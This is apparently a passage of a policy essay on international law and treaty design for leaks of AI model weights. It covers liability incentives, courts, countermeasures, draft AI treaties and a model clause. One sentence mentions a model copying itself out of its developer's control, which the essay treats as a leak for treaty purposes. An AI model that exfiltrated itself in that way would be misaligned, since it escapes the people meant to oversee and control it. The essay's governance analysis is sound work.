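Strict liability could discourage a government from reporting a leak. Suppose a leak will cause $100 million of damage if A says nothing and $40 million if A warns C. If A stays silent, C has a 30 per cent chance of tracing the attack to the leak. Assume that A has a duty to warn, and that a court would be equally likely to find its earlier supervision careful or careless.

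| Rule | Expected cost to A if it reports | Expected cost to A if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A pays for carelessness and for failing to warn | 50% of $40 million = $20 million | 30% of $80 million = $24 million |
| A pays for all damage, regardless of fault | $40 million | 30% of $100 million = $30 million |

The $80 million is the $60 million that a warning would have prevented, plus half of the other $40 million. A saves money by reporting under the fault-based rule, but under strict liability it saves money by keeping quiet unless the chance of being caught is above 40 per cent.

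The figures are invented, and other factors could change the result. Strict liability gives officials less reason to avoid creating evidence of weak security, because A pays whether or not it was careless. A government may also report a leak because it fears for its reputation or needs help from other states. But the firm usually learns of the leak first, and if it must pay regardless of fault, it may hide the leak from A as well.

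A treaty could restore the incentive by halving the payment for a state that reports promptly. In the example, reporting would then cost A $20 million, while staying silent would cost it $30 million. Doubling the payment for a state that hides a leak would also work, but general international law does not allow punitive damages, so states would have to agree to it expressly. American aviation has used a similar discount for reporting since the 1970s. Pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations can usually avoid a penalty, and the authorities learn about dangers they might otherwise have missed.

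A compensation fund would go further, because A would lose nothing directly by reporting. But if the fund paid whether or not A warned anyone, A would also lose nothing by staying silent. The fund should pay the victims in either case and then recover the cost of the avoidable damage from a state or firm that knew about the leak and hid it.

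## Bringing a claim, and writing clearer rules into a treaty

C could have a good claim but nowhere to bring it, because no international court can hear a case against a state that has not accepted its jurisdiction. Without a court, C can negotiate or take limited measures of its own. A treaty could make a future claim much easier, but the AI treaties researchers have drafted so far contain little about guarding weights and nothing about compensation for a leak.

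### Who may claim

Article 42 of the Articles on State Responsibility treats C as an injured state if A owed the duty to C individually, or if A owed it to many states and the breach specially affected C. Shutting down C's hospitals would satisfy the second test.

If the hospitals are private, C brings the claim on behalf of its nationals, who must normally try A's courts first. The International Law Commission's 2006 articles on diplomatic protection waive that requirement when the victims had no relevant connection with the state they blame, as with people exposed to fallout from Chernobyl. A hospital that had never dealt with A or its firm should be exempt.

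Under Article 48, a state that suffered no harm can also bring a claim if the duty protects a collective interest. The Gambia did this when it sued Myanmar over its treatment of the Rohingya, and the International Court of Justice accepted its standing in 2022. One of C's neighbours could ask A to end the breach, promise not to repeat it and compensate C, which would help if C were too dependent on A to bring its own claim. No court has held that states owe the whole world a duty to guard weights, but a treaty could settle that question in one sentence.

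### Finding a court

About 75 states have accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over legal disputes in general. Only one of these four hosts of well-known AI developers has an acceptance in force:

- The United States ended its acceptance in the mid-1980s, while Nicaragua was suing it.
- France ended its acceptance in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand sued over its nuclear tests in the Pacific.
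- The People's Republic of China has never made one.
- The United Kingdom still accepts the Court's jurisdiction, but not for disputes with present or former members of the Commonwealth. It also requires six months' written notice of a claim and can change its acceptance at any time, so C's notice would give it time to close the door.

A can also agree to a particular case after the dispute arises, as France did when the Republic of the Congo and Djibouti sued it over criminal investigations. Otherwise, C needs a treaty with a disputes clause. The 2024 UN cybercrime convention has one, but parties may opt out of that clause. The convention is also about punishing hackers rather than making firms secure their files.

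Patients in C might try the European Court of Human Rights if the weights leaked from France or the United Kingdom, but their prospects are poor. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), the court refused to hear climate change claims that young people in Portugal brought against other European states, because the applicants were outside those states' jurisdiction.

C could instead persuade the UN General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, as the Assembly did on climate change. A could not block the request by refusing consent. The opinion would not be binding and would probably address states' duties in general, but it could resolve whether any duty covers weights.

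Winning a judgment does not guarantee payment either. In 1986 the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance with the *Nicaragua* judgment, and all four states in the list have a veto.

### National courts, secret evidence and settlement

C's own courts would be more convenient, but foreign states are generally immune there from claims over acts of government, such as regulating a developer. This immunity covers even very grave wrongs. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi war crimes sue Germany in Italian courts.

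Some countries make an exception to state immunity for deaths and injuries on their own territory. The 2004 UN convention on state immunity, which is not in force, would limit that exception to cases where the person responsible was in the territory at the time. A's regulator was in A, so the convention's exception would not apply. The hospitals could still sue the firm, which has no immunity.

Secrecy may be as much of a problem for C as for A. If C knows which server the gang used only because an ally intercepted its messages, the ally may refuse to let C show them to a court. The International Court of Justice can sit in private, but both sides normally still see the evidence. Arbitrators have more freedom in handling secret evidence. In *Guyana v. Suriname*, the tribunal appointed an independent expert to decide disputes over which archive documents Suriname could withhold. An expert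 could similarly read the firm's server logs and report to the tribunal only the time at which someone copied the weights and whether an alarm sounded.

The most likely good outcome for C is a negotiated payment. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the two countries settled without going to court. The United States agreed to pay $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the dead and injured, and China paid $2.87 million for damage that protesters had done to American missions. A pending case can help bring about a settlement. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed when its navy shot down an Iranian airliner, as part of a deal that ended Iran's case in The Hague. C should also ask for things that A can easily grant, such as a direct line between their cyber agencies.

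### What C may do on its own

C is free to be unfriendly. It can cut aid to A or refuse visas to the firm's staff, because it has no obligation to provide either. A countermeasure goes further, since C breaks an obligation it owes to A, and the only justification is that A broke the law first. Articles 49 to 53 set these conditions:

- The aim must be to make A comply, not to punish it. The leak is over, so C can press only for what A still owes, such as a warning, action against the gang's servers or compensation.
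- C must first demand that A comply, then announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. It can skip the announcement and the offer if it needs to act urgently to protect its rights.
- The measure must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, allow C to resume its obligation later.
- C may not use or threaten force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with A's diplomats and embassy.
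- C must stop once A has complied. It must also suspend the measure if the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court that can make binding decisions.

Governments disagree about how the notice rule applies online. The United Kingdom said in 2018 that it did not accept a duty to always give warning before responding to a covert cyber intrusion, because a warning could reveal British capabilities.

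Suspending an air services agreement would be a fairly safe choice. In 1978 arbitrators accepted an American plan to stop Air France flying to Los Angeles, after France prevented Pan Am from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris. C could stop A's airlines from flying to C until A agreed to pay, then let them resume the next day. Tariffs would be a worse choice if both states belong to the World Trade Organization, which has its own procedure for retaliation.

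Hacking back is riskier. Suppose C tells A on Monday that the gang is running the model on a server in A, and A does nothing. On Thursday C breaks into the server, saves an image of the disk and stops the program. If C's operation violates A's sovereignty, it could still be a lawful countermeasure against A's failure to act, and the saved image makes it largely reversible. Disabling the whole data centre would harm hundreds of other customers and be very hard to defend as proportionate.

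C takes any countermeasure at its own risk, and an honest mistake is no defence. Suppose C grounds A's airlines for a month, which costs them $40 million, and investigators then find that the gang had used an open-weight model. C would have to compensate A, and A could take countermeasures until C paid. Because it is hard to prove which model an attacker used, C should begin with unfriendly but lawful steps.

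When C does not know who is responsible, it might plead necessity under Article 25. The plea does not require a wrong by A, but C must face a grave and imminent peril, have no other way to avert it, and not seriously impair another state's essential interests. Stopping a server while ventilators are failing might qualify, but seizing money to pay for the damage would not.

Article 54 leaves open whether other states may take countermeasures on C's behalf. In 2019 Estonia said they could in response to cyber operations, while France said they could not.

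### What the draft AI treaties leave out

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Its parties take on no obligations specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

Researchers have drafted stricter treaties, mostly to slow or stop the development of dangerous AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) comes closest to a duty to guard weights. It would require states to regulate anyone who develops or uses a model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. It gives "information security requirements" as one example of a suitable rule, but doesn't specify how strong the security must be. *International Agreements on AI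 Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would require information security audits and let a network of national AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains the most detailed treaty text. MIRI is an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than people. The 15 articles restrict training, chips and research, but none requires a state to protect weights from theft. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) mentions security standards at monitored data centres, which might incidentally protect the weights stored there.

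The draft treaty could create new places to steal a model from, because its technical body may ask for copies during training and when training ends. Any treaty that gives an international body full copies of a model should settle who pays if that body loses them.

Under this draft, a state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An Executive Council could then demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions. However, the Council would need consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block a finding against itself.

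The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow sabotage and military strikes, as a last resort, against a state trying to build superintelligence. A's carelessness would not trigger such an attack, but B might face one if it trained a stolen model beyond the treaty's limits. The draft justifies these strikes as self-defence, even against states that never joined. This is legally doubtful, because the UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and a treaty cannot remove a non-member's protection from force. In a companion version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the drafters acknowledge they are "not well-versed in international law".

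### Borrowing from the nuclear material convention

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is a better model for custody rules, because states wrote it to protect dangerous material from theft.

| Question | Nuclear material convention | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must states guard the dangerous item? | Yes, in use, storage and transport | Only through general regulation of developers | No express duty for weights |
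| What must a state do after a loss? | Tell the states concerned as soon as possible and help recover the material | Report threats to global security | Answer other states' questions |
| Who decides disputes? | Arbitrators or the International Court of Justice, unless a state opts out | Whoever the parties agree on | The Executive Council |
| Who compensates victims? | No rule | No rule | No rule |

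Some of the convention's provisions would suit model weights with little change. A state may not export nuclear material without assurances that it will be protected in transit, and a similar rule could stop a firm from sending a full copy of its weights to a university whose server still uses an old password. The convention also makes the licence holder primarily responsible for carrying out security measures.

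The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material also has weaknesses that an AI treaty should avoid. States adopted the amendment covering domestic storage in 2005, but it took almost 11 years to enter into force. China opted out of the disputes clause, and the United States opted out of it for disputes about the amendment.

### How strict to make the duty

An obligation of result would be simple to apply, but governments would probably refuse to sign a treaty that imposed one, because no state could be sure of meeting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls securing weights against them one of the hardest problems in the field.

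An obligation of conduct is more realistic, and the EU already imposes one on firms. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's code of practice treats model security as a continuing duty that depends on the risk and includes independent tests and simulated attacks. But under such an obligation, every claim becomes an argument about what was reasonable. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring states to make proper efforts against theft and to guarantee a few things entirely within their power, such as having an inspector and a list of every copy.

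The treaty itself could specify the required level of security. Parliaments would then know what they were accepting, but SL4 as RAND described it in 2024 may be too weak by 2030. A technical body could update the level faster. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the body's director could change some limits immediately for 30 days, after which the Executive Council would have to approve the changes.

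States may dislike giving officials that power. Shipping law has a good compromise. Many technical amendments take effect automatically unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half the world's merchant tonnage, object. The body could also add new methods as they mature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that it would take one to five years to make sure weights never leave the data centre where the developer trained them.

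### Which weights to cover

Most proposals identify dangerous models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Miotti would start regulating at 10²¹ operations. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher 2026) would start at 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, at least 100,000 times higher, and only for models shown to be exceptionally capable.

Counting training operations is easier than measuring danger, but a fixed threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite a rate at which the number of operations needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years and fall below the threshold while remaining just as dangerous. Stauffacher therefore proposes that the UN's scientific panel on AI review the threshold regularly.

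Testing what a model can do is more relevant, although a firm might delay the tests or a state might dispute them. Too broad a rule also has drawbacks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restrictions without other safeguards push users towards models with less oversight. A narrow list seems best, provided it includes altered copies. Otherwise a firm could round the weights, as someone did with Miqu, and claim that the result was a different file.

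Protection should begin during training and end when the firm publishes the model or securely deletes it, as in the EU code. The code also covers a model that copies itself out of the firm's control, and a treaty should count this as a leak.

### Deadlines, fault and money

The nuclear convention's phrase "as soon as possible" leaves room for argument about what was possible. A deadline in hours is clearer and gives C's hospitals a better chance. However, early reports are often wrong, and a firm that waits to be sure will miss the deadline. EU cybersecurity law deals with this by requiring many important organisations to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one within a month. The deadlines should run from when the firm has good reason to suspect a leak, even without proof.

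If the treaty presumed that A was at fault once C proved a leak, it would help with C's worst problem, which is that A and its firm have the records. A diligent government could rebut the presumption with its inspection reports, so it would have a reason to keep good ones. But A might have to reveal secrets to defend itself, and the presumption would give it another reason to hide a leak. A hostile state could also steal weights, publish them and demand compensation, so the treaty should bar claims by any state that took part in the leak.

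Strict liability with a cap would compensate C even if the thieves had beaten sound defences, and insurers would know the most they might have to pay. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that EU law already makes suppliers of commercial software liable for defects without proof of fault. A leaked model is a harder case, because the firm never supplied it to the gang. The cap would leave most victims of a catastrophe unpaid, and strict liability gives firms a reason to hide leaks. A fund that developers paid into would protect victims if the firm went bankrupt, but careful developers might resent paying for leaks from careless ones.

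### Compulsory arbitration

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects that powerful states would comply with an AI agreement mainly to protect their reputations if there were no technical means of enforcing it. Compulsory arbitration would add some pressure, because A could not stop the case by refusing to take part. For example, Russia refused to take part when the Netherlands brought an arbitration under the law of the sea convention over Russia's seizure of the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise*. The tribunal still awarded the Netherlands about €5.4 million in 2017, and Russia paid €2.7 million in a 2019 settlement.

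The main objection is that the states that matter most may refuse to join. China rejected the 2016 award in the South China Sea case brought by the Philippines, and the United States never joined the law of the sea convention. But accepting arbitration would also benefit A, because C must suspend its countermeasures once A has ended the breach and the case is before a tribunal.

A state might also leave the treaty to avoid being sued. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal from an agreement limiting AI, and Scher and colleagues propose 12 months. Leaving would not normally cancel a claim over an earlier leak, but the treaty should say so.

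### A model clause

These paragraphs combine the better options:

1. Each party must make anyone in its territory who holds covered weights, including its own agencies, list every copy, have two people approve every transfer and meet the current security level. It must inspect each holder at least twice a year.
2. A technical body decides which weights to cover by testing what the models can do. It removes a model once an equally capable one is free to download. A higher security level takes effect after 90 days unless a third of the parties object.
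3. A holder must tell its government within 24 hours of having good reason to suspect a leak. The government must warn the other parties within another 24 hours, but may leave out details that would help a thief.
4. If covered weights leak, the state of origin must pay for the harm they cause, unless it proves that it met paragraph 1 or that meeting it would not have prevented the leak. A state that took part in the leak cannot claim.
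5. If the state of origin proves this, a fund financed by developers pays the victims up to a fixed limit.
6. If the states do not settle a dispute within 90 days, either may take it to arbitration. An independent expert may examine secret evidence for the tribunal.

The clause would make the biggest difference in the case of the leak from the open server. Under present law, C would struggle to establish a duty or a breach, and probably no court could hear its claim. If A and C had both accepted the clause, A would have broken paragraph 1 before the leak by having no rules on weights. A would also struggle to show that the leak would have happened even if it had complied, because a second person checking the transfer would probably have noticed that the folder was public.

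The firm discovered the mistake after nine days, so C would have received a warning by the eleventh day. If the gang attacked on the fifteenth, the hospitals would have had four days to prepare. If A had required no reports and sent no warning, C could take that breach to arbitration too.

C would still have to prove that the gang used one of the 60 downloaded copies, or a copy that a downloader had passed on.
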